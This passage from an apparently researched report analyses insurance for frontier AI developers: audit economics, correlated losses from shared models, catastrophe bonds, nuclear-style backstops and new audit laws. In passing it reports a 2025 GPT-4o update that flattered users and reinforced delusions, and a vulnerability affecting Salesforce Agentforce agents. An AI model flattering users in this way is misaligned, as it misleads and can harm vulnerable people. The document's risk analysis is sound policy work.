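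A cleared model's pure premium when 30% of models are defective is higher than a flagged model's when only 2% are. An insurer with no audit but a good estimate of how common defects are could price more accurately than one with an audit and a bad estimate.

The insurer could estimate the true share of defective models by counting how many its auditors flag, but that takes many audits. In 20 audits, it should expect about two flags if 2% of models are defective, three if 10% are, and five if 30% are. Any of those counts could easily occur by chance at all three rates. Enough comparable audits may be hard to collect, because there are only a few frontier developers and each new model may differ from earlier ones.

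An insurer that thinks the three shares equally likely would use the average, 14%, and charge a pure premium of $7 million. For 20 unexamined models, it would collect $140 million towards claims. But its expected claims would be $20 million, $100 million or $300 million, depending on which share is right. As with an uncertain liability rule, selling more policies doesn't cancel this error. This is partly why insurers add a margin for uncertainty.

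Pure premiums are proportional to severity, so if the loss would be $2 billion instead of $200 million, every pure premium in the table is ten times too low. Deployment records could help estimate severity by showing how many people use the model for risky purposes, but insurers can't predict a jury's award from them. A policy limit protects the insurer from this error, but the developer is still exposed to losses above the limit.

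### Would safe developers volunteer?

An audit reduces adverse selection only if developers differ in ways it can detect. There is some evidence that they do. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models had similar abilities, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies had different safeguards.

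A safe developer still has to worry about false alarms. Suppose the insurer uses the one-in-ten estimate, and a developer somehow knows that its own model is sound. It has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged and facing the $20 million pure premium, so it would pay

10% × $20 million + 90% × $2.35 million = $4.1 million

on average. That is $0.9 million less than it would pay without an audit. If the audit costs the developer $1 million, it should decline, even though its model has no defect.

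The developer would change its mind if the audit raised fewer false alarms. If the audit wrongly flagged only 2% of sound models, the developer would pay $2.9 million on average and save $2.1 million. An insurer could also keep the original audit and let developers prove that a flag was a mistake. If this second check were perfect, a sound model's pure premium would be about $2.1 million, a saving of nearly $2.9 million.

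The insurer can also make it expensive to refuse an audit. Suppose half of the developers who apply are careful, with a 2% chance of a defect, and half are careless, with an 18% chance. If the insurer assumes that developers who refuse an audit are careless, it will charge them a pure premium of $9 million. After an audit, careful developers would pay $4.3 million on average and careless ones $5.7 million. Even with $1 million added for the audit, both groups would rather accept the audit than refuse it.

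But the audit only partly separates careful developers from careless ones. The careful developer pays $4.3 million for cover that will cost the insurer $1 million, while the careless one pays $5.7 million for cover that will cost it $9 million. At that price, a careful developer might still go without insurance. One pass-or-fail result isn't enough to show how careful a company is, though several clean audits would be more convincing.

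Some developers might volunteer to be audited for reasons other than the premium. Ge and Zhu suggest that insurance could serve as a certificate of quality, which would help a company sell to nervous customers. But a developer also has to consider how an injured person's lawyer could use a bad audit report.

### Pricing from a single setting

Researchers have proposed three ways to price AI risk without past claims. The most precise one works for a system that makes a yes-or-no decision. For example, a program that reads mammograms scores each scan, and its operator chooses a threshold above which women are called back for more tests. Raising the threshold means that fewer healthy women are called back but more cancers are missed. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki estimate the liability at each threshold and propose that the insurer require a particular threshold as a condition of cover.

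In the screening example, only 0.8% of women have cancer, so a program that recalled nobody would be 99.2% accurate. The threshold that maximises accuracy catches about 1% of cancers. The threshold that minimises losses in the worst 5% of scenarios catches 67% of cancers and recalls 15.9% of women. Choosing the threshold for accuracy makes those worst losses 77% higher in screening, and almost four times as high for women who already have symptoms or a suspicious scan.

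The researchers had no data on claims against such programs, so they built 1,000 cost scenarios from data on doctors' malpractice and medical spending. They assumed that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim and that a typical payment in screening is $250,000. The resulting premiums were 24% above expected payouts in screening and 20% above in the diagnostic setting. American medical liability premiums exceed expected losses and claims-handling costs by 22% to 32%, so the modeled premiums look realistic.

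The table converts their main results into dollars. It assumes that the insurer requires the safer threshold, and that the screening service reads 50,000 scans a year and the diagnostic service 6,000.

| The service's old threshold | Setting | Value of the insurance to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Already the required one | Screening | About $1.8 million |
| Already the required one | Diagnostic | About $0.7 million |
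| Maximised accuracy | Diagnostic | About $10.5 million |
| Minimised average losses | Screening | A loss of about $0.9 million |

The last service loses because it has to recall many more healthy women, which costs more than it saves on capital for bad years. The gains in the first two rows also depend on the assumption that the service must hold capital against large losses and can hold less once it has insurance. The assumed amounts come from banking rules because no such rules exist for AI liability. A company that no regulator requires to hold capital might gain nothing.

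An insurer can check a threshold cheaply from a configuration file and a log of decisions. Frontier models have no equivalent setting because most of their answers aren't yes or no, so this check suits a narrow medical tool better than the general model behind it.

### Pricing from what an agent did

Xu and colleagues propose pricing cover from an agent's recorded actions, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. In their simulation, it stopped low-risk customers from subsidising high-risk ones. When every customer instead paid the same price for an agent, those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms paid $55,000 too little. The overcharged customers then left, and the price for everyone else rose.

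More accurate prices didn't reduce the worst losses. On 1,000 real coding runs, those losses fell only when the researchers simulated intervening before a risky action took effect, for instance by sending it to a person for review. Intervening in 18.8% of runs reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Similarly, the average claims cost in the audit example fell only after a repair.

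Even with good data, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administration only 24% of the time when it added a small charge for extreme losses. A much larger charge raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

The dollar amounts are the weakest part of the study. Its loss estimates are based on public incidents because no insurer has a history of settled claims for AI agents. An expert review left 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, which supports the rules for sorting runs but not the dollar amounts assigned to them. An insurer would also need old logs to set a price before the policy begins, so the method works only if the developer has kept its deployment records.

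### Pricing from test scores

Trout and colleagues use the term "quasi-actuarial" data for test scores that would stand in for claims history. Suppose an AI adviser gives harmful financial advice in 3 of 10,000 realistic test conversations and has a million conversations a year. The insurer would expect 300 harmful answers a year. If one in 100 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $50,000 on average, the pure premium is $150,000 a year.

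The test provides only the first of those numbers. Usage records can provide the number of conversations, here one million, but the insurer still has to guess how often a harmful answer leads to a claim. If the true figure is one in ten, the pure premium is $1.5 million. The full formula also adjusts for the system's design, the industry that uses it and the risk of many losses at once.

Test scores have two advantages over claims. They describe the current system, whereas claims mostly concern older versions. They can also distinguish between two products built on the same model when one has much better safeguards. But the proposal includes no data showing that products with better scores have fewer claims. It is also mainly about businesses that build on frontier models, and there are enough of these businesses for an insurer to pool. To cover a frontier developer, the insurer would need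 scores for thousands of uses.

Trout and colleagues point to cyber insurance as evidence that careful underwriting is profitable. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the best-performing 25% paid an average of 29% of premiums in claims and related legal costs, well below the market average. However, these insurers count as the best performers because they had the lowest ratios of costs to premiums, so luck alone would produce some of the gap.

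### What insurers say they would charge

Trout asked insurers what they might charge if a law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. For limits up to a few hundred million dollars, he reports rates of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit per year. The table compares these with the typical rates he gives for two ordinary kinds of cover.

| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Premium for a $200 million limit |
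|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $600,000 to $6 million |
| Frontier AI catastrophes | 6% to 10% | $12 million to $20 million |

The frontier rates come from conversations about a market that doesn't exist yet, so they are much weaker evidence than prices actually paid. Trout also expects insurers would probably refuse to offer limits much above $500 million.

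The rates give a rough idea of how high insurers think the risk is. Insurers typically aim to pay 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout. If they did so here, expected claims would be 2.4% to 6% of the limit, equivalent to paying out the full limit once every 17 to 42 years. Their estimate may be lower, since an insurer that is unsure of its estimate will add a larger margin.

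If a clean audit earned the 25% discount that the best cyber customers get, a developer would save $3 million to $5 million a year on a $200 million policy. That would pay for a $1 million audit several times over. But Trout thinks the major developers could afford the full premium, so the discount alone may not persuade them to open their records.

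## Does an audit help when one failure causes thousands of claims?

An insurer can price each of its AI policies correctly and still go bankrupt if all the policies pay out together. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies. An audit can make the cause less likely and show an insurer how many of its customers are exposed to it. But an audit can't supply the money to pay the claims, and private insurers probably won't put up enough for the worst failures.

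### What a shared model does to a bad year

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss. The table shows how the cost of a bad year depends on how many policyholders share a model.

| How the losses are connected | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Claims in a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $100 million | $31 million | About $190 million |
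| Four unrelated models, each shared by 250 customers | $100 million | About $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| One model shared by all 1,000 | $100 million | About $1 billion | $10 billion |

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of losses so severe that it has only a 1-in-200 chance of happening. This insurer would need more than 50 times as much capital if the losses came from one shared model than if they were independent.

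Even a weak connection matters. If N is the number of policies, p the chance of a loss, L its size and ρ the correlation between any two policies, then

standard deviation = L × √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 between losses raises the standard deviation from $31 million to $104 million, and selling more policies would barely reduce it relative to expected claims. If losses were independent, an insurer that expanded from 1,000 policies to 100,000 would cut its standard deviation from 31% of expected claims to 3%. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would never fall much below 100% of expected claims, however many policies the insurer sold.

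Now suppose an audit leads the developer of the shared model to make repairs that halve the chance of failure. Expected claims fall to $50 million, but a failure would still cost $10 billion. The insurer could reduce that loss by finding out which model each customer uses and selling no more than 250 policies that depend on any one model. Customers may not be able to provide this information, because a hospital, for example, often doesn't know which model its software supplier has built on. The developer's deployment records are a better source, since they at least list the software firms that pay for the model.

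### How many customers depend on the same model?

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. They took the figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elsewhere they call it a share of the market, which is slightly different, and neither measures how much an insurer's own customers would lose. If the three had equal shares of that 80%, a failure at one of them would affect about 270 of the 1,000 policyholders.

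Such failures have already happened on a small scale. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users and sometimes reinforce their delusions, and the company withdrew it a week later. Researchers also found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Using several providers would protect an insurer from a fault in one of them, but not from an attack that works on every company's models or a court ruling that makes all developers liable.

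Trout and colleagues point out that most firms that build on these models keep a second provider ready. A backup helps when a model stops working, but in the dosing case the model keeps producing answers, so nothing prompts the hospital software to switch. They also argue that developers replace their technology so quickly that hidden faults don't build up for decades the way they did with toxic chemicals. Replacing the model would stop new injuries, but patients who had already taken the wrong dose could still sue.

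The same insurer may also have covered several of the defendants. If it sold the developer a $50 million policy and sold 300 hospitals $5 million each, one wrong rule could cost it $1.55 billion. Before signing, it would need to check its hospital policies as well as the developer's records.

For now, insurers reduce this risk with low policy limits and exclusions for failures of an upstream model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions as a temporary measure, but warn that an insurer can't enforce them without good logs. To show that the model caused the wrong dose, a claims investigator might give the model the doctor's question without the hospital software. An audit that checks whether those logs exist would therefore help the insurer refuse the claim, but it wouldn't help the hospital.

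### How much can private insurers pay?

According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company. He told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that they can't afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

American property and casualty insurers hold more than $1 trillion in surplus, which is their assets minus what they expect to owe. But the same surplus backs policies on houses, cars and factories, so an insurer commits only a small part of it to any one event. If 20 insurers each have $20 billion in surplus and none will risk more than 1% of it on one developer, together they can offer at most $4 billion, however good the audit is.

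In practice insurers offer less for liability. CSIS notes that a large company can buy several billion dollars of property cover. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's large ships against other people's claims arrange about $3.1 billion for a single accident. American nuclear insurers, with almost 70 years of experience, provide $500 million per site. That makes it easier to believe Trout's estimate that insurers would offer a frontier developer little more than $500 million.

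Trout and colleagues also say that private markets could survive an AI catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect the government to carry most of the cost of anything larger. Their estimate is compatible with the $500 million figure, which is for one buyer, because many insurers would share the larger loss across thousands of policies.

### Mutuals and pools

Several structures could raise more money than an ordinary policy. An audit would do a different job in each.

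| Structure | Who pays for a large loss | What an audit contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Captive | The developer that owns it | Almost nothing, since the owner already has the records |
| Industry mutual | All the member developers | Fewer failures, if members act on what the auditors find |
| Compulsory insurers' pool | All participating insurers | Knowledge of how many policies share a model |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A safety rating that affects the price |
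| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Nothing, unless the law makes it a condition |

Leung and colleagues expect captives and mutuals to form first, then reinsurance pools, then bonds, and finally a government backstop. They reason that the later structures need a clear definition of the event that triggers payment, and nobody has agreed on one for AI.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Suppose five developers form one and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. Each member's expected share of losses is $100 million a year, but after a disaster each owes $2 billion. Members would therefore have a strong reason to inspect one another. But they are competitors with training methods to protect, so the mutual would need its own auditors, who could see the records without passing them to other members.

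Trout and colleagues offer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), owned by American power companies, as a model, but it mainly covers its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, not injuries to the public. The shipping clubs are a closer precedent because they pay claims that other people bring against their members. They spread those claims over thousands of ships, though, and five AI developers can't spread their risk as widely. If one attack worked against all five, they would all need to claim at once.

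A pool brings together insurers rather than their customers. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after Provisional IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the London terrorism insurance market. An insurer that joins must pass all its terrorism cover for commercial property to the pool, so it can't keep the low-risk buildings and pass on only the high-risk ones. An AI pool might require every insurer that sells AI liability cover to contribute. Forty insurers contributing $25 million each would provide $1 billion.

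One team of auditors could then inspect a developer for all 40 insurers. The insurers could also combine their customer lists to see how many policies depend on the same model, which none of them can see alone. Leung and colleagues say the difficulty is deciding which businesses count as AI users and belong in the pool.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already cover some hurricane and earthquake losses through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers published a version for AI in which investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it.

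The money for these bonds is there from the start, so nobody has to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt, but this makes the cover expensive. AI Frontiers assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for similar cover. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, and that the market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, such bonds provide about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

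The payment trigger is hard to write. If it depends on a court's decision, the kidney patients in the dosing case would wait until after their 2034 lawsuit, and the investors' money would stay locked up until then. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to computers, would release the money sooner, but that event would never occur in the dosing case. A third option pays when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. That avoids arguments about who was at fault, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of losses a careless developer caused.

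AI Frontiers proposes using audits to produce a safety index, with developers paying more if they score worse. If the safest developer paid 10% and the least safe paid 14% on $100 million each, the difference would be $4 million a year. AI Frontiers itself says frontier developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million probably wouldn't change much.

It also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. That may be right, but the bonds might also fail to sell because investors didn't understand them. Investors would also want a higher return simply because an AI catastrophe would probably push down their technology shares at the same time.

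### How Price-Anderson works

Most proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Power companies would not build reactors without accident insurance, which private insurers would only partly provide. Congress required operators to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available and added a government guarantee of $500 million. From 1975, it gradually replaced most of that guarantee with a charge on operators. For large reactors, the system now has these layers.

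| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Charge after an accident | The owners of all participating reactors | About $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion from about 95 reactors |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $5 billion of harm, the insurers would pay $500 million and the reactor owners would pay $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The law limits each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year, so collecting the owners' share would take two years. Raising the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

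For large reactors, American law now caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and commits Congress only to consider what else victims need. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times what those layers would provide. Trout and colleagues describe the top layer as the government's, as it was in 1957.

The law also makes liability easier to insure. The operator's cover extends to its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether the power company or the maker of a valve was to blame. After a serious release of radiation, the operator must give up its main legal defences, and victims don't have to prove negligence. An underwriter can therefore concentrate on the plant's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began paying evacuees' living expenses within days, and eventually spent about $71 million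 on claims and legal costs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, sends expert teams to evaluate each plant roughly every two years. American Nuclear Insurers and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited also employ engineers who visit plants, recommend changes and influence premiums. Trout and colleagues credit these visits with helping insurers rate nuclear incidents accurately by the 1970s, even though the insurers had little loss data. But the insurers' visits supplemented a full-time regulator's work. No American regulator permanently stations inspectors at a frontier AI developer, so an insurer's auditors would have less to build on.

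### Could AI have the same system?

CSIS cautions, with good reason, that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator, whereas a model's failure could injure people through thousands of businesses in every sector. Making the developer legally responsible for all those claims, as Price-Anderson effectively does with the reactor operator, would solve part of the problem because there would be only a handful of companies to insure and inspect.

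A different problem is that so few companies would share the bill. Raising the nuclear industry's $15 billion from five AI developers would require $3 billion from each, almost 20 times the charge per reactor. They would owe it just after an AI disaster, when customers might be leaving and investors might refuse to lend. The main safety advantage of this layer is that a developer that knew it could face such a bill would have good reason to want its competitors audited.

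CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered backstop but wait to put it into effect. Nobody seems to have calculated how large the layers should be for AI. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch for AI that has $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues use the $500 million figure to describe the nuclear system under Price-Anderson, which also has an industry layer of about $13 billion, and they label the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative.

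The backstop is one of four CSIS proposals. The others are a national database of AI incidents, a working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions, and licensed private bodies to verify AI systems. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model, sponsored the CSIS paper.) The working group would map which losses businesses can't insure and set a date by which insurers must state whether each line of business covers AI. These statements would help with accumulation risk, because an insurer can't add up exposures it hasn't acknowledged. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risk from 2019.

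CSIS wants the incident data first, because without it Congress would have to guess how large the backstop should be. That is sensible, but it reverses the order followed for nuclear power, where the government promised a backstop before there was much experience and reduced it as the industry grew. If Congress waits for good data, a catastrophe could happen before the backstop is in place.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

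Abraham and Sharkey predict that the market will develop by itself, so a backstop may be unnecessary. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard, because an AI backstop could make policyholders less careful even in years when it pays nothing. Under the terrorism scheme that Congress created in 2002, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible and charges nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this has made policyholders less careful.

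In return, the government could ask for conditions such as audits, security measures or a yearly fee. It could also share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. Private auditors could not produce these scores, which would bear directly on the chance of the largest losses.

### Should the law make developers buy cover?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. Trout, who works for AIUC, makes the case in more detail. His main concern is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that would eliminate the danger.

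Trout rejects a mandate that is "broad, shallow and permissive". He would require cover with high limits, but only for catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. He would not let a developer satisfy the law with a captive insurer that it alone owns, because no outsider would then have a reason to object to a dangerous release. He would prefer one specialised insurer for the whole industry, ideally a mutual, which would prevent developers from shopping around for the insurer with the easiest inspection.

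The limits insurers might accept are too low to achieve what Trout wants. If a $500 million policy covered the developer in the example, the insurer's expected loss from the catastrophe would be $500,000 a year, so it would have little reason to pay for a $1 million audit, let alone for safety research. With a $50 billion limit, the expected loss would be $50 million and a thorough audit would clearly be worth buying, but no private insurer would sell that policy. A mutual backed by charges on its members could come closer, but the members would have to find the money, and the smallest developers might have to leave the business.

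A single insurer would also have great power over the industry. If the law required its cover, refusing to insure a model would amount to banning it, and a false alarm in an audit could stop a safe model. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to let private companies, which answer to no voters, set public safety standards. A mutual would be less likely to overcharge because its customers own it, but they might press its auditors to be lenient.

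Trout considers other objections, including that the risk is hard to price and that compulsory insurance might displace direct regulation. The second objection seems serious, because a legislature could cite the insurance requirement as a reason not to write safety rules. The nuclear industry has both compulsory insurance and safety rules, and its insurers have never had to decide alone whether a reactor was safe enough to run.

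## Who should audit, how often, and what follows from a finding?

Frontier AI has no resident government inspectors like those at nuclear plants, so an insurer first has to decide who should do the audit. The table compares five candidates, and its ratings are judgments.

| Auditor | Expertise | Access to records | Independence | Cost of clearing a bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own staff | Usually low | Whatever the insurer can demand as a condition of cover | Good, though the insurer wants the sale | Claims, up to the policy limit |
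| A certifier tied to the insurer | Good at testing | The same | Mixed | Reputation and future commission |
| A verifier that the developer hires | Good | Deep, where a law requires it | Weak | Reputation, and possibly its licence |
| A government institute | Good, including secret weapons tests | Mostly by agreement | Good, apart from politics | Embarrassment |
| A mutual's inspectors | Very good | Deep, as a condition of membership | Mixed, because rivals own the mutual | A share of the claims, through its owners |

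The last column matters because strict auditors can lose business. Suppose a lenient audit passes a model that raises the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 2% to 4%. The insurer's expected claims rise by $1 million a year. An outside verifier pays none of those claims, and if it charges the client $1 million a year, being lenient may help it keep that fee.

An insurer has less incentive to audit carefully when claims arrive late. One that sells claims-made cover in 2027 and withdraws in 2030 won't pay the kidney patients who sue in 2034, however badly it judged the model. A certifier has even less at stake. AIUC, which certifies systems under AIUC-1, sells no policy to an applicant that fails, and Beazley pays the claims. Beazley could hold back part of AIUC's commission until the claims are in, but in the dosing case that would mean waiting seven years.

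A mutual's inspectors would understand the technology best. Trout points out that they would also have more freedom than a captive's inspectors, because no single member controls a mutual's board. But no mutual exists for AI yet.

### Should developers choose their own auditors?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that AI developers shouldn't hire their own auditors. An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can shop around for one that is, so competition makes the audits worse. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies that issued the securities they rated.

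John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). When investors paid Standard & Poor's and issuers paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. The gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants that were required to have pollution audits. Some plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

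Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they visited also reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that payment alone made the difference. The repeat readings may have mattered as much, and they are harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney twice, but two competent teams can search the same model and find different faults. An insurer could ask a second team to rerun a sample of the first team's tests, or give the auditors models with planted faults.

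Supporters of developer-paid verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products and charges their manufacturers. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it started in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay today because a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a serious test. But a frontier model can injure people who never chose to use it.

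Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and make the insurer responsible for verification. He concedes that in an extreme catastrophe an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would bankrupt it. For those risks he would keep government oversight, make insurers disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

### The case for licensed verifiers

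The rival proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that compete to assess developers. Supporters argue that legislators know less than developers about the technology and write rules that soon go out of date, while specialist firms can keep revising their tests. CSIS favours licensing because it would give underwriters information they can't collect themselves. All the insurers sharing one developer's risk could also use the same report, as they could in a pool.

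A licence also gives the verifier something to lose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, the government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified didn't meet the required standard. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This defence is sensible, but it might encourage verifiers to recommend many unnecessary fixes.

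Weil objects that the government would need enough expertise to overrule the verifiers' technical judgments, and that with such expertise it would have less reason to rely on the verifiers. That may be too pessimistic, because checking a sample of the verifiers' work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

The two proposals can also be combined. Weil would let an insurer hire an independent firm to do the evaluation, and that firm could in principle hold a licence. The best arrangement available now is probably a specialist firm that the insurers choose and pay, with the cost included in the premium. The firm would have the verifier's skills and would answer to a client that loses money if the audit is wrong.

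### What the law requires

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes further than the California and New York laws. The other audit rules are voluntary, apply to auditors, or haven't passed.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | May an insurer see the report? |
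|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly compliance audit | Only the redacted version, unless the developer agrees |
| California SB 813 | Law | Nothing of developers; the state will designate expert verifiers | Only if the developer agrees |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a registry by 2029 | Registration of auditors | Only if the developer agrees |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest developers | The redacted audit would be public |
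| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | No legal right |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. That rule could exclude the developer's own insurer, which would lose money if somebody sued the developer. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar rule, so Weil's plan would need an exception.

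An insurer would learn something from the Illinois audit, because it has to assess the developer's internal controls. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own plan for preventing the kinds of catastrophe that California's SB 53 covers, so a developer could pass even if its model still contained the wrong dosing rule.

The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms this and says the law takes effect on 1 January. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but was describing a version that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. In the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, so either side can use it.

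From 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have made them wait 12 months after the audit before joining the company. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an insurer's private inspection probably won't need a registered auditor.

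The FRONTIER Act would override state audit requirements such as Illinois's. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still with House committees in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

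The verifier's conclusion might not help much with pricing, because the bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet that standard and still be likely to cause expensive claims.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, an insurer that wants a dependable promise of access to records should write one into the policy.

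None of these rules gives an insurer a right to the full report, but an insurer can refuse to quote without it. Trout and colleagues recommend using existing audit reports to speed up underwriting. The insurer should keep its own copy of the report, or a hash of it, because Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted report only while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. If the developer retires the faulty model in 2028, it could destroy the report in 2033, a year before the kidney patients sue.

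### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

In the earlier pricing example, a model that passed its audit had a 4.7% chance of a hidden defect. Suppose the developer updates that model every month, and each update has a 2% chance of adding a defect. After three updates, the chance that the model has at least one is

1 − 0.953 × 0.98³ = 10.3%

which is slightly higher than the 10% the insurer assumed before the audit. After twelve updates it is 25%. Updates can also remove defects, so the true figure might be lower, but the insurer can't tell without looking again.

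| When the insurer looks again | Longest wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At each renewal | A year | Nobody checks the updates in between |
| After notice of a major change | Days or weeks | The developer decides what counts as major |
| All the time | Hours or days | It may need a live feed of confidential data |

Weil suggests a new review after a new frontier training run, a release of the model's weights, or the appearance of abilities beyond those the auditors tested. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification includes adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Both lists could miss a small update with large effects, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A policy could catch some of these by requiring notice and a short retest for every update.

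Weil also compares AI cover to workers' compensation insurance, where the employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll and settles any difference from its actual payroll at the end of the year. A developer could do the same with its usage, which would adjust the premium for extra customers but not for a riskier model.

Continuous monitoring has worked best in cyber insurance, where, according to Trout, cloud companies that already hold information about the policyholder help insurers. Trout and colleagues want model providers to play a similar role for businesses that use AI. This arrangement doesn't work when the policyholder is the model provider, because the provider would be reporting on its own conduct.

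An insurer can do some monitoring as an ordinary customer. It can buy access to the model and ask the 100,000 dosing questions from the earlier example every week. At one cent per question, each round costs $1,000, or $52,000 a year, far less than a full audit. The developer might learn to recognise the questions, so the insurer would have to vary them. The insurer would still need the developer's cooperation to see incident files and internal safety tests.

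The insurer also needs some power to act on what monitoring finds. Many American states let an insurer cancel a business policy during its term only for listed reasons, such as unpaid premiums or a substantial increase in risk. An insurer that wants to respond mid-policy should therefore agree with the policyholder, before coverage starts, which changes allow it to reopen the terms.

### What should an insurer do with a finding?

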